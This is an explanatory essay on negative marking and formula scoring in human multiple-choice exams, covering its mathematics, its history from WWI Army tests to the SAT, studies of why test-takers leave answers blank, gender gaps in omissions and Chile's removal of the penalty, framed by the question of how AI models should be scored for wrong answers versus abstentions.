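# Penalties for wrong answers in human exams and what they show about grading AI models

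## How penalties for wrong answers work and where they came from

Some exams deduct marks for a wrong answer but not for a blank. The practice is most common on multiple-choice tests, where a person who knows nothing can still guess correctly. Test designers have argued for roughly a century about whether a wrong answer should score lower than a blank. When it does, test-takers who are unsure of an answer must choose between risking marks and leaving the question blank. Without a penalty, they do best to answer every question, including those they had no time to read.

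AI researchers now face the same choice about penalties, because most tests of language models give zero for both a confident wrong answer and "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes penalizing models for errors and cites human exams as precedent, including India's national entrance exams and earlier versions of the SAT, the American college admissions test.

### The scoring rules

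Number-right scoring, usually called accuracy in AI evaluation, gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. Negative marking is any rule that subtracts marks for a wrong answer but not for a blank. Formula scoring is negative marking that deducts 1/(k-1) of a point for a wrong answer on an item with k options. The deduction is a quarter of a point with five options, a third with four, and a full point on a true-false item. A question left blank is called an omission and scores zero under all of these rules.

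The fraction comes from a crude model of test-taking, in which a person either knows the answer to a question or guesses at random among all the options. Frary's *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a 1988 teaching text for the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls this model simplistic before deriving the formula from it.

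Suppose, then, that somebody knows K answers, guesses blindly on G further questions and omits the rest. With average luck, G/k of the guesses come out right and G(k-1)/k come out wrong. The marker cannot see which right answers were lucky, but on this picture every wrong answer is a failed guess, so the number wrong, W, equals G(k-1)/k. The number of lucky hits, G/k, is therefore W/(k-1). Subtract those from the number right, R, and what remains is K:

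FS = R - W/(k-1)

In Frary's example, an examinee takes a test of 50 questions with five options each, and gets 25 right, gets 12 wrong and omits 13. The formula score is 25 - 12/4 = 22. Under the formula's assumptions, this person knew 22 answers and guessed on 15 questions, getting 3 right and 12 wrong. Roberts, in *Let's Talk About the "Correction for Guessing" Formula*, describes the five-option case as four wrongs making a right, because the marker infers one lucky guess from every four errors and subtracts a point for it. The penalty is larger when there are fewer options. In Roberts' example, 38 right and 12 wrong gives a score of 35 on a five-option test but 26 on a true-false test.

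When nobody omits a question, the formula changes no one's rank. W then equals n - R, where n is the number of questions, so the formula score becomes (kR - n)/(k-1), which rises linearly with the number right. The formula can change the ranking only when someone omits a question. Roberts gives the example of two examinees who both get 38 of 50 questions right and are equally ignorant of the other twelve. One guesses wrongly on all twelve and scores 35, while the other omits four, gets eight wrong and scores 36.

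### When an answer is worth giving

The examinee's problem is different from the marker's. Call the penalty L and the probability that one's answer is right p. Answering then brings p - (1-p)L points on average, and a blank brings zero. The first is larger whenever

p > L/(1+L)

The right-hand side is the answering threshold. It is zero when there is no penalty, so any guess is worthwhile, and it rises to one half when the penalty is one point.

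| Penalty L | Answering threshold | Item on which a blind guess breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | none |
| 1/4 | 20% | five options |
| 1/3 | 25% | four options |
| 1/2 | 33% | three options |
| 1 | 50% | true-false |
| 3 | 75% | none |

An examiner can also choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. To make answering worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t, the penalty has to be t/(1-t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75%, and 9 points for 90%.

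The last column of the table gives the neutral penalty, the one at which a blind guess has the same expected score as a blank. Substituting L = 1/(k-1) into the threshold gives 1/k, the chance that a blind guess succeeds, so the deduction in formula scoring is the neutral penalty. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014), a blog post on the SAT's old quarter-point deduction, illustrates this with five blind guesses. One right answer and four wrong ones add up to zero, the same score as five blanks.

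Even when a penalty makes guessing neutral on average, individual scores can still vary widely by luck. On a test of 50 five-option questions, people who guessed at every one would average zero with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1920s textbook, warned that zero is the most likely single score for a guesser but that most guessers will get a different one. It recommended a longer test as a remedy.

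Under a neutral penalty, examinees also gain on average by guessing when they have partial knowledge, meaning they can rule out some options or favor one but can't be sure of the answer. Frary gives the example of 15 four-option questions, with an examinee who can eliminate one wrong choice on each. Guessing among the remaining three should yield 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a formula score of 5 - 10/3, or 1⅔ points. Omitting all 15 would score 0.

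The threshold is useful only to people who are well calibrated, meaning that their stated or felt confidence closely matches how often they are right. It is also a rule for getting the best score on average, which is not what everyone needs. According to Frary's answer key, an examinee who needs a mark well above what their ability would predict should guess at every opportunity, because they can reach that mark only through lucky guesses.

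### Paying for blanks instead

A teacher who dislikes negative marks can give students the same incentives by awarding credit for blank answers. If a test deducts L points for each wrong answer, the teacher can add L points per question to everyone's total and divide the result by 1+L. A right answer is then worth 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and a blank L/(1+L). This rescales every total in the same way, so the ranking of students doesn't change. The best decision on each question doesn't change either, as long as any pass mark is rescaled too.

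The credit for a blank equals the answering threshold, which is perhaps easier to understand this way. A blank is worth L/(1+L) for certain, and an answer with probability p of being right is worth p on average, so an examinee should answer when p is larger. On the five-option test, Frary's examinee gets a fifth of a point per blank, so 25 right answers and 13 omissions score 27.6 instead of 22, though the two scores carry the same information.

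Frary notes that a standard textbook, Ebel and Frisbie's *Essentials of Educational Measurement*, presents this version alongside the usual one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also treats the two as equivalent. They are mathematically equivalent, but we can't determine from the algebra whether a nervous candidate feels the loss of a quarter-point and the gain of a fifth in the same way.

### From army tests to the SAT

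Frary writes that when multiple-choice tests came into wide use, many educators thought students did not deserve any points they gained by guessing. They also thought the scores were too high, because the same students did worse on comparable tests that required them to write in their answers. Deducting points for wrong answers brought scores down to a more familiar level. The dispute over guessing was part of a wider distrust of testing that goes back to the 1920s. *Educational Measurement* (2026) connects this distrust with the field's early ties to intelligence testing and eugenics.

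The US Army was subtracting errors by the First World War. Slate's *Army Literacy Test Used on Recruits in WWI* (2013) reproduces a test of yes-or-no questions, such as whether tendrils terminate in cerebral hemorrhages. The score was the number right minus the number wrong. A score below 6 marked a recruit as illiterate, and the top band, college level, ran from 36 to 42. The Army presumably subtracted errors to offset guessing. If the test had 42 questions, as the top band suggests, a recruit who could not read and guessed every answer would have averaged 21 right, enough to place him in the band for grammar school literacy without the deduction.

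By the 1920s psychologists were checking whether subtracting wrong answers helped, using two standards that are still central today. Reliability is how far scores would repeat if the same people took an equivalent test. Validity is how far scores measure or predict what the test is meant to measure or predict. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, Ruch and Stoddard, and then Paterson and Langlie, found right-minus-wrong scores less reliable than a plain count of right answers. Wood found them more valid in four out of five examinations with more than fifty items. These findings do not strictly conflict, because a scoring rule can be less reliable but more valid, but they gave test designers little guidance.

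*Procedures in employment psychology* also describes a different way to choose the deduction, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out. His score is R + CW, where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers, and C is the constant that makes the scores correlate best with the outcome the tester wants to predict. C is usually negative, so wrong answers usually lower the score. Thurstone's method needs no theory of guessing, because it sets the deduction by how well wrong answers predict that outcome.

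Large testing programs mostly used the simpler fraction. The War Department's *Manual for the General Classification Tests* (1941), for the test the Army used to sort new recruits, includes a table for finding a third of the number of wrong answers, the deduction that formula scoring prescribes for questions with four options. Diamond and Evans, in *The Correction for Guessing*, describe this kind of scoring as the typical way of weighting answers before computers, if anyone weighted them at all. Frary explains that adjusting each question separately was impractical when tests were scored by hand, so every question on a formula-scored test in effect had to have the same number of options.

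The College Board, which runs the SAT, introduced formula scoring fairly late, in December 1953. Smithsonian Magazine's *100 Years Ago, Students Across the U.S. Took the First SAT* dates the first sitting to June 23, 1926, when more than 8,000 students had about an hour and a half for 315 questions.

The College Board did so with little support from research. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952), a review for Educational Testing Service, which assembles the SAT, had found the effect of guessing instructions on validity indeterminate. It also listed partial knowledge and differences in willingness to gamble among the factors that undermine the mathematical model. The Board's reasons had more to do with conduct and fairness. Under number-right scoring, the honest advice is to attempt every question, but some thought it educationally unsound,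 even immoral, to tell students to guess at things they knew nothing about. Leaving the advice vague seemed worse, because bolder candidates would guess anyway and gain an advantage over the rest. The Board would not tolerate even a small advantage of that kind when college places were at stake.

A candidate could therefore score below zero. On the 90-question verbal section of the late 1960s, the lowest possible score was about -22, though almost nobody scored below -10. The Board had evidence that differences among negative scores were meaningful, so it preserved them in the reported scale instead of rounding negative scores up to zero.

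For years after the formula was introduced, test instructions commonly told candidates not to guess when unsure. The psychometrician Frederick B. Davis objected in 1967 that candidates who followed this instruction would, on average, score lower than equally able candidates who ignored it and guessed after eliminating an option. Later instructions warned only against wild guesses among all the options and encouraged candidates to answer on a hunch. The College Board eventually dropped the deduction.

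### Why "correction for guessing" is a misnomer

The formula's usual name in this literature is the "correction for guessing." Frary calls this a severe misnomer because the score the formula produces does not approximate what a person would have scored if guessing had been impossible.

Formula scoring assumes that people either know an answer or guess blindly, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, describes as "usually totally implausible". Roberts works through an example in which the assumption fails. A person taking a 50-question, five-option test is certain of no answers but can narrow 20 of the questions to two options. If they guess on every question, they should get 10 of those 20 right and 6 of the other 30, for 16 right and 34 wrong. Their formula score is 7.5, which, taken at face value, means they knew seven or eight answers, even though they were sure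 of none.

False beliefs, by contrast, make the formula deduct too much. A student who gets twelve questions wrong because a teacher taught the material wrongly has not guessed, yet the formula still deducts three points for lucky guesses that never occurred. The corrected score also doesn't match the score on a fill-in-the-blank test, because people can recognize answers they could not have produced. Finally, the formula reduces the effect of luck only to the extent that people guess less. Frary points out that an examinee who has an exceptional run of good guesses does as well, relative to others, under formula scoring as under number-right scoring.

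Lord still found formula scoring clearly superior to number-right scoring under a different assumption about how examinees behave, and he called for experiments to test that assumption. The neutral penalty also does not depend on the assumption that examinees either know an answer or guess blindly. If each wrong answer loses 1/(k-1) of a point, a blind guess among k options gains nothing on average, whatever the guesser knows about the rest of the test. The formula is a poor estimate of how many answers a person knows, but it removes the average gain from blind guessing as its designers intended, provided that test-takers understand the scoring rule and act on it.

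## Why test-takers leave blank questions they could answer

Test-takers often don't respond to the scoring rule as its designers intended. Under formula scoring, someone who wants the highest expected score has no reason to leave any question blank, yet people leave many blank and lose marks by doing so. Some misunderstand the rule, and others know more than they think.

### Why answering costs nothing on average

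Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that for a person who wants the highest expected score, answering is always at least as good as omitting. The result follows from the formula in a few steps. On a question with k options, an examinee attaches some probability to each option. These probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/k, and the largest of them, p, can't be smaller than that average. Choosing the favored option under the neutral penalty then brings, on average,

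p - (1-p)/(k-1) = (kp-1)/(k-1)

The expected score from answering is zero when p equals 1/k and positive when p is larger. A blank always scores zero, so omitting a question is as good as answering when every option looks equally likely, and worse in every other case.

Massengill and Shuford (1966) had reached the same conclusion in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, a report for the US Air Force. They drew a triangle in which each point stands for one way of dividing confidence among three options, and worked out the best response at every point. Under number-right scoring, the triangle divides into three regions, one for each option. The penalty leaves the boundaries in place and changes only the exact center, where confidence is equal across all three options and omitting becomes as good as answering. *What Pupils and Teachers Should Know About Guessing* (Massengill and Shuford, 1967) told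 pupils always to guess, with or without the penalty.

The gain from partial knowledge is small on each question but adds up. Frary's examinee, who ruled out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and then guessed, gained an average of 1⅔ points, or a ninth of a point per question. In another of his examples, ruling out two of five options on 24 questions gains an average of 4 points. An unlucky guesser can still lose points. On the 15 questions, the chance of finishing below zero is about 21%, and the worst possible result is a loss of 5 points.

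The argument holds only if the penalty is neutral or smaller. If a wrong answer on those 15 questions lost a full point, each guess would lose a third of a point on average, and the examinee should leave them all blank. The argument also applies only to questions with a fixed list of options. Massengill and Shuford point out that people guess on fill-in-the-blank questions too, because anyone who can think of a few possible answers has in effect written their own multiple-choice question. But the best answer they can think of may have only a 5% chance of being right, and with a quarter-point penalty they would then do better to leave the question blank.

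### When the examinee is misinformed

The probabilities in this argument are the examinee's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. Suppose an examinee rules out the right answer to a four-option question because of a false belief. Guessing among the other three options then always loses a third of a point, although the examinee expected to gain a ninth of a point on average. Frary notes that a timid examinee with the same false belief does better by leaving the question blank.

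Test-takers can be misinformed fairly often and still gain from guessing. If Frary's examinee had wrongly ruled out the right answer on 3 of the 15 questions, guessing on all of them would still add a third of a point on average. With 4, it would lose a ninth of a point. The break-even rate is one wrong elimination in four, the same as crossing out options at random. People with a few false beliefs should therefore still guess, as long as their eliminations are better than chance overall.

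Misinformation also lowers scores under other scoring rules. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test* (1980) compares six methods and shows that a misinformed examinee always has a lower expected score than a completely ignorant one. On a four-option question with number-right scoring, for instance, the misinformed examinee gets nothing and the ignorant one averages a quarter of a point by guessing. Formula scoring lets examinees avoid the loss by leaving the question blank, since a blank scores more than a wrong answer.

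Some test writers deliberately elicit misinformed answers by choosing wrong options that match typical mistakes. In *Multiple-choice math tests*, Andrà and Magnano (2011) looked for blind guessing in entrance tests at the University of Turin, which had four options per question and no penalty for wrong answers. They fitted several statistical models to the answers of 500 students in 2004 and 409 in 2005. For math questions, a model that assumed even the weakest students got a quarter of the answers right by luck gave a lower reliability estimate than a comparable model without guessing (0.944 against 0.954 in 2004, and 0.915 against 0.930 in 2005). For vocabulary and grammar questions, which a separate group of philosophy students answered, assuming guessing raised the estimate from 0.957 to 0.979.

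Andrà and Magnano suggest one reason is that a student who makes a common calculation error will find the resulting number among the options and choose it, believing it is correct. They call their results preliminary, and the differences are small.

### Telling people when to guess

Frary reprints the wording that Davis proposed in 1967 to replace the old instruction not to guess, which had rewarded candidates who ignored it. It told them that they would lose a fraction of a point for each error, but that they should answer even when unsure, especially if they could eliminate an option or had a hunch. It ended by advising them that it was better to omit a question than to "guess wildly among all of the choices given."

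That last piece of advice isn't quite true for the candidate, because a wild guess has the same expected score as a blank. Leaving a blank is better only for the examiner, because the score then depends less on luck. As Budescu and Bar-Hillel put it, in a line quoted by Andrà and Magnano, "Guessing is bad for test makers, not necessarily for test takers." If examiners told candidates that they lose nothing on average by answering everything, candidates might leave no blanks, and formula scoring would then rank them exactly as number-right scoring does.

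Advice about partial knowledge is also hard to word because candidates have to judge whether they know a little about a question or nothing, and many judge badly. Those who eliminate the correct option because of a false belief, and then guess as the instructions advise, lose marks. Frary warns that some groups may be largely unable to follow such complex directions. He also thinks some candidates need encouragement to guess when they can eliminate only one option, particularly if they aren't certain that it is wrong.

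Budescu and Bar-Hillel think the advice to answer with partial knowledge is generally helpful, but problematic for people who are not fully rational or who want something other than the highest expected score. They prefer number-right scoring because differences in motivation and in how people judge uncertainty affect it less. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali went further and called formula scoring an "irrational" practice. The proof alone doesn't support a judgment that harsh, because even if omitting questions gains candidates nothing, the examiner could still get a better measurement if candidates omit only the questions they know nothing about.

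### Do people omit only what they don't know?

Lord's case for formula scoring assumes that when people omit a question under formula scoring, they would have guessed at random on it under number-right scoring. Koball (1988) explains in *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* that if this is true, formula scores are more reliable than number-right scores. One way to test the assumption is to ask people afterward for their best guesses on the questions they omitted. If Lord was right, they should do no better than chance.

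Most studies have found that test-takers do better than chance on questions they had left blank. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) lists nearly a dozen such experiments, including those of Sherriffs and Boomer in 1954, Slakter in 1968, and Cross and Frary in 1977, and reports that the added answers tend to raise scores. Frary summarizes two of the 1977 studies. In one, he and Cross tested a single group under both sets of directions and found that people beat chance on the questions they had omitted under formula scoring. In the other, Rowley and Traub found above-chance results even on questions where people believed they knew nothing.

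Medical students at Maastricht University answered true-false questions with a third option, "don't know", and afterwards replaced every "don't know" with true or false. In two sets of results, they got 4.5 and 5.9 percentage points more of these questions right than expected from random guessing. This raised their total scores, counted as right minus wrong, by an average of 2.5 and 3.4 percentage points. The standard deviation of scores was 11 points, so caution could account for a noticeable part of the gap between two students.

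Not every study agrees. Angoff and Schrader compared large equivalent groups in 1984 and concluded that they had no reason to expect better than chance results on omitted questions. Albanese reanalyzed their data two years later and estimated above-chance success in one phase of the study. He also discussed problems with their method, such as the use of volunteers. Studies that have people return to questions they left blank also have a weakness, because the second look gives them extra time on those questions.

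Higham got around this problem by having participants answer every question once and mark each answer as either "go for points" or "guess". Answers marked "go for points" earn a point if right and incur the usual deduction if wrong. Answers marked "guess" score zero, as if they had been omitted, but the experimenter can still see whether they were right. Arnold and colleagues used this procedure in three experiments with 120 students at the University of Southampton, who took general-knowledge tests. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum. The best omission rate and the best score are estimates from a model of how well each person could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

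| Type of question | Omitted | Best omission rate | Actual score | Score if every answer counted | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-false | 32% | 12% | 43 | 45 | 50 |
| Two options | 24% | 10% | 54 | 58 | 61 |
| Four options | 27% | 9% | 55 | 59 | 61 |

Students left far too many questions blank on all three types of test. On the two-option and four-option tests, they would have scored significantly higher if they had answered every question.

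In the first two experiments, Arnold and colleagues also told students after each test how many answers they should have omitted, and had them change their choices to match. About 62% of the answers that students moved into the "go for points" column were right on the true-false tests, and about 71% were right on the two-option tests. Average scores rose to 48 and 61, significantly above the scores for answering everything.

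Arnold and colleagues treat this as evidence against the advice never to leave a question blank. But the experimenters calculated the number from each student's marked answers to the same test, which no candidate can do during an exam.

In the four-option experiment, they instead took the number from an earlier test, and the scores did not differ significantly from those for answering every question. The findings are also compatible with Budescu and Bar-Hillel's proof, which makes an exception for misinformation. Omitting an answer raises the expected score only if that answer is less likely to be right than a blind guess.

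Experience alone doesn't seem to stop students from leaving too many questions blank. In an earlier classroom study by Higham and Arnold, psychology students omitted 25% of questions on average when 10% would have been best, and they got no closer to the best rate over three exams. Those students got a small bonus for right answers they marked as guesses, which gave them some reason to hold back. Explicit advice worked better in the four-option experiment, where students who had received it were more likely to omit the right number of questions on a later test.

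### Why people hold back

Some test-takers leave blanks because they mistakenly believe that random guessing lowers one's score on average. Frary reports that surveys confirm this belief is common. People also leave blanks when there is no penalty. Andrà and Magnano cite figures from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, for 1984, shortly after it adopted number-right scoring, under which wrong answers lose no marks. Only 44% of examinees answered every question, and about 3,000 people, or 5%, omitted 20 or more. Some presumably ran out of time, and others may have misunderstood the rule or kept to an old habit.

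Test-takers may leave a question blank because they underestimate their chance of being right or because they demand too much certainty before answering. For example, one person might believe an answer has a 20% chance of being right when the real figure is 50%, while another correctly estimates 50% but wants 70% before risking a mark. A two-option experiment by Arnold and colleagues offers some evidence that students demand too much certainty. The threshold for answering was 50%, yet students reported an average confidence of 57% in the answers they marked as guesses. However, the experiment had only 15 students, and the confidence scale started at 50%, so the average could not have been below the threshold.

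A person may also understand the rule and judge the odds correctly but still dislike the gamble. Risk aversion means preferring a certain result to an uncertain one with the same or a somewhat higher average. A candidate just above the pass mark could sensibly decline Frary's 15 guesses, because a 21% chance of losing marks may matter more than an average gain of 1⅔ points.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a lost mark feels twice as bad as a gained mark feels good. On a four-option question with the neutral penalty, a test-taker then needs more than a 40% chance of being right to want to answer, up from 25%. Someone who has eliminated one wrong option has a 33% chance and will leave the question blank, while someone who has eliminated two has a 50% chance and will answer.

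The wording of a scoring rule can change these attitudes even when the incentives stay the same. On a five-option question, an examiner could give 1 point for a right answer, a fifth of a point for a blank and nothing for an error. Or the examiner could start everyone at full marks and deduct nothing for a right answer, 1 point for a blank and 1¼ points for an error. The answering threshold is 20% under both rules, but leaving a blank is a sure gain under the first and a sure loss under the second. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks to escape a loss.

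Bereby-Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests*, described hypothetical exams and asked people how certain they would need to be before answering. People were more willing to guess when they expected a low grade, or when the scoring rule made them think in terms of losses. A final experiment with a task resembling a real test found the same pattern. This suggests that the threat of losing marks does not always make candidates more cautious. Most of the choices were hypothetical, however, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in an exam.

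Temperament probably affects several of these causes, since timid people may doubt what they know as well as dislike losing marks. Cross and Frary found that the points people gained by answering omitted questions were related to personality, and Frary names timidity and reticence as possible reasons for omitting too much. He adds that studies conflict on how common such behavior is. Hakstian and Kansup (1975), cited by Andrà and Magnano, found that formula scoring also measured an "additional trait" largely unrelated to the abilities being tested.

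Clearer instructions can help test-takers who misread the rules, and feedback can help those who underrate their knowledge, but neither is likely to remove a dislike of losing marks. Two test-takers who know the same amount can therefore get different scores. If caution is more common in one group, for example among women, that group will lose marks for a reason unrelated to its knowledge.

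## Who omits more: gender differences and the Chilean reform

On many tests that penalize wrong answers, women leave more questions blank than men. Swineford reported in 1941 that boys were more willing than girls to gamble on test questions in several subjects. A woman who omits a question may know less about it, feel less sure of what she knows, or be more reluctant to risk a mark. These explanations are hard to separate using ordinary exam records, which don't show how people would have answered the questions they omitted.

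### An experiment with SAT questions

Baldiga (2012), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, collected those missing answers in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Her 406 participants, 191 men and 215 women, took a test of 20 history questions from practice material for the SAT II, the College Board's subject tests. She removed one wrong option from each question, leaving four. A right answer earned 1 point and a blank earned nothing. For a wrong answer, some participants lost nothing and others lost a quarter of a point. The quarter-point penalty was smaller than the neutral penalty, so even a blind guess gained a sixteenth of a point on average, and the answering threshold was 20%.

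Participants then accepted or declined 20 gambles with the same payoffs as the test questions. One gamble offered a 75% chance of winning a point and a 25% chance of losing the test's penalty for a wrong answer. Finally, they answered all 20 history questions again, this time with no option to skip, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Baldiga set the payments so that participants earned most, on average, by reporting their true estimates. She could then compare men and women who knew the same amount, felt equally sure and had similar attitudes to risk.

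Without a penalty, all but one of 102 participants answered every question. With the quarter-point penalty, men omitted 1.57 questions on average and women omitted 2.84. Baldiga told about half of the penalized group that the questions came from real SAT practice tests, to make the task feel more like an exam. Both sexes omitted fewer questions after hearing this, but women still omitted about twice as many as men.

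| Description of the test | Omitted by men | Omitted by women |
|---|---|---|
| History questions | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| SAT subject test | 1.06 | 2.04 |

Differences in knowledge explained little of the gender gap in omissions. When participants had to answer everything, men got 12.7 questions right on average and women 11.9. After Baldiga adjusted for whether each person could answer each question correctly, women were still about 6 percentage points more likely than men to omit a question. That is a large difference, because participants omitted only about 11% of questions overall.

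Men and women with the same knowledge gave similar estimates of their chances of being right, and adjusting for this confidence barely changed the 6-point gap. Risk aversion explained roughly a third of it. On average, the riskiest gamble that men accepted had a 39% chance of winning, compared with 43% for women, and adjusting for this difference reduced the gap to about 4 points.

Baldiga could not explain the rest of the gap. She suggests that women may learn to be less assertive, or that women may feel worse about a wrong answer and men about a missed right one, but she had no data to test either idea. Some of the gap could also come from errors in measuring risk aversion, since about a quarter of the penalized participants chose inconsistently among the gambles, for instance by declining one and accepting another with worse odds.

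Participants' estimates for the questions they had omitted are perhaps the most surprising result. On average, men thought they had a 54% to 56% chance of being right on these questions, and women 61% to 62%, both far above the 20% threshold. Participants actually got only 39% of them right, so they overrated their answers and omitted the questions anyway. This better fits the explanation that people demand too much certainty before answering than the explanation that they underrate what they know.

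### When an omission costs marks

Someone who omits many questions doesn't necessarily get a lower score than they deserve. That depends on how well they would have answered those questions. Suppose a person omits m questions and would have got a fraction q of them right. With a penalty L, answering them all would change the person's score by an average of

m[q - (1-q)L] = m(1+L)(q - t)

where t is the answering threshold. The omissions cost marks on average only if q is above t, and they save marks if q is below it.

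Baldiga's participants would have gained by answering the questions they omitted, since they got 39.1% of them right and needed only 20% to break even. Each blank lowered their score by about 0.24 points on average. The next table applies the same success rate to other penalties, but only as an illustration, because people would omit different questions if the penalty changed.

| Penalty L | Answering threshold | Average change from answering an omitted question |
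|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.39 |
| 1/4 | 20% | +0.24 |
| 1/3 | 25% | +0.19 |
| 1/2 | 33% | +0.09 |
| 1 | 50% | -0.22 |

With a full-point penalty, the people who omitted more of these questions would have had the better strategy. A finding that women omit more is therefore weak evidence about fairness unless we also know the size of the penalty and have some evidence of how they would have answered the questions they skipped.

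In the experiment's 20-question test, women omitted 1.27 more questions than men, which at 0.24 points each comes to 0.3 points. Baldiga estimated that women scored 0.47 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, lower than men with the same knowledge. That difference was enough to move a woman down nearly five places in a ranking of about 150 people. After Baldiga adjusted for the number of questions omitted, attitudes to risk, and confidence, the difference shrank to 0.17 points and was no longer statistically significant.

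Among both men and women, more risk-averse participants scored lower than equally knowledgeable participants who took more risks. Scores rose when participants had to answer every question. Among those who took the test without the SAT description, women gained 1.07 points and men gained 0.40. Participants who faced no penalty had already answered everything, and they did no better on the second attempt, so the extra time probably does not explain the gains.

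The experiment had small stakes and no time limit. Participants earned 50 cents a point, while an applicant's choice of university can depend on an entrance exam.

### Contests and entrance exams

In *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) tested the effect of the scoring rule in a regional math contest in Madrid. They worked with the organizers of the 2016, 2017 and 2018 contests and analyzed 9,906 tests by 7,833 students aged about 10 to 17. Boys took about two thirds of the tests. Each test had 25 questions with five options. A right answer earned 5 points and a wrong answer earned nothing. A blank earned nothing on the first 13 questions and 1 point on the last 12.

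The last 12 questions use the other form of formula scoring, which gives credit for blanks, and the answering threshold is again 20%.

Girls omitted more questions than boys in both parts of the test. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations when a blank earned nothing and 0.14 wider when a blank earned a point. Girls also scored 0.21 standard deviations lower than boys under the first rule and a further 0.05 lower under the second. In a ranking with about 1,000 places, girls were on average about 51 places behind boys under the first rule and about 10 places further behind under the second.

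The change in scoring rule probably widened the gap. The two parts were similarly difficult, and in the contests of 2013 to 2015, when one rule covered the whole test, Iriberri and Rey-Biel found no sign that boys and girls reacted differently to the earlier and later questions. But the added 0.05 is only about a fifth of the total score gap under the second rule, so most of girls' disadvantage was present without any reward for blanks.

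Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute most of the gender difference in guessing to risk aversion, but their evidence for this is weaker. They measured risk aversion by asking students when they had answered questions in the part of the test that rewarded blanks, with choices ranging from only when "absolutely sure" to "always". A student who says she answered only when absolutely sure is describing how she omitted questions, so the measure would predict omissions even if something other than risk aversion caused them. Baldiga's gambles are a better measure because they don't involve any test questions.

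The Madrid figures may understate the effect of an ordinary penalty. Espinosa and Gardeazabal showed that rewarding blanks and penalizing errors are equivalent only for people who are indifferent to risk, and that risk-averse people omit more under the penalty. In a field experiment on a microeconomics test, however, Krawczyk found that describing a question as a chance to gain or a chance to lose did not change whether students answered it. This counts against the large effect of wording in real exams that the mostly hypothetical experiments of Bereby-Meyer and colleagues had suggested. Women omitted more questions than men in Krawczyk's experiment too.

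The gender gap in omissions on Turkey's university entrance exam depends on the subject and on what applicants studied at school. Atwater and Saygin (2020), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess on High-Stakes Standardized Tests*, analyzed the first-time test takers among 10,000 randomly selected applicants from 2008. The exam deducted a quarter-point for each wrong answer on five-option questions. Turkish students choose a track in high school, such as science and mathematics or social sciences, and the track determines how much each section counts toward their placement.

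Atwater and Saygin had only the totals of right, wrong and omitted answers in each section, so they measured unwillingness to guess as the number of omitted questions divided by the number omitted or wrong. An applicant with 10 omitted and 30 wrong answers gets 0.25. Wrong answers lower this score as if they were guesses, although some come from false beliefs. If men in a subject hold more false beliefs than women, they will look more willing to guess than they are.

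Atwater and Saygin found that women in the science and mathematics track were less willing to guess than men, and that this gap was larger in math and on harder questions. They found no significant difference in the other tracks. The published version of their paper, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* (2021), also reports that men omitted more literature questions than women did.

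A general dislike of risk can't explain this pattern by itself, because it should make the same women more cautious in every section. Atwater and Saygin found similar gaps in science and social science, although science counted for much more in this track. How good applicants think they are at a subject may be part of the explanation. Among applicants with the same number of right answers, men were more likely to call themselves good at math, science and social science, and women were more likely to call themselves good at literature. Adjusting for these self-ratings made the gender gap smaller.

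Baldiga found no gender difference in confidence, but she chose history questions because she expected people to see history as more neutral than math or verbal skills. The two findings are compatible if men and women differ in confidence mainly in subjects that people associate with one sex.

*Gender and task rewards in exams* also reports that women were more likely to omit questions when the subject carried a high reward, by 13% relative to the mean. The pattern appeared in male-dominated subjects such as physics and math. Men more often answered and got the question wrong. If most of men's extra answers were wrong, women may have lost few or no marks by omitting questions.

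### The Chilean reform

Chile stopped deducting marks for wrong answers on the PSU, its national university entrance exam, in the 2015 admission round. The Council of Rectors, made up of heads of Chilean universities, announced the change in its notice *Weightings*. Applicants received the first results under the new rule in December 2014.

*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (Coffman and Klinowski, 2020) uses the reform to test whether the penalty had put women at a disadvantage. This requires comparing the gender gap before and after the reform, rather than women's scores alone, because everyone's score can change when the deduction disappears. If nothing else affected the relative performance of men and women at the same time, the change in the gap is the effect of removing the penalty.

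After the reform removed the penalty for wrong answers, a large gender gap in omitted questions became smaller. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high-performing test-takers and in math, social science and chemistry. The change in scores is more informative because nobody has a reason to leave a question blank without a penalty, so the rule change alone could largely explain the smaller gap in omissions. Scores would change in women's favor only if women had been omitting questions they could answer well enough to gain marks.

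The formula above suggests why high performers might gain most. With five options and a quarter-point penalty, a weak student who would get 20% of her omitted questions right loses nothing on average by leaving them blank. A strong student who would get 40% right loses an average of a quarter of a point on each, so if the penalty leads her to omit ten questions, she loses about 2.5 points.

The contest in Madrid fits this explanation only in part. Iriberri and Rey-Biel found a gender gap in guessing of 0.26 standard deviations among high-ability students and no significant gap among low-ability students. So able girls there had more to lose from each blank and were also more cautious relative to boys. In Baldiga's laboratory experiment, by contrast, the sharp difference was in the lower-scoring half of participants, where men omitted 1.08 questions and women 3.09 when she described the test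 as an SAT. The three groups differed in age, selection and stakes, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

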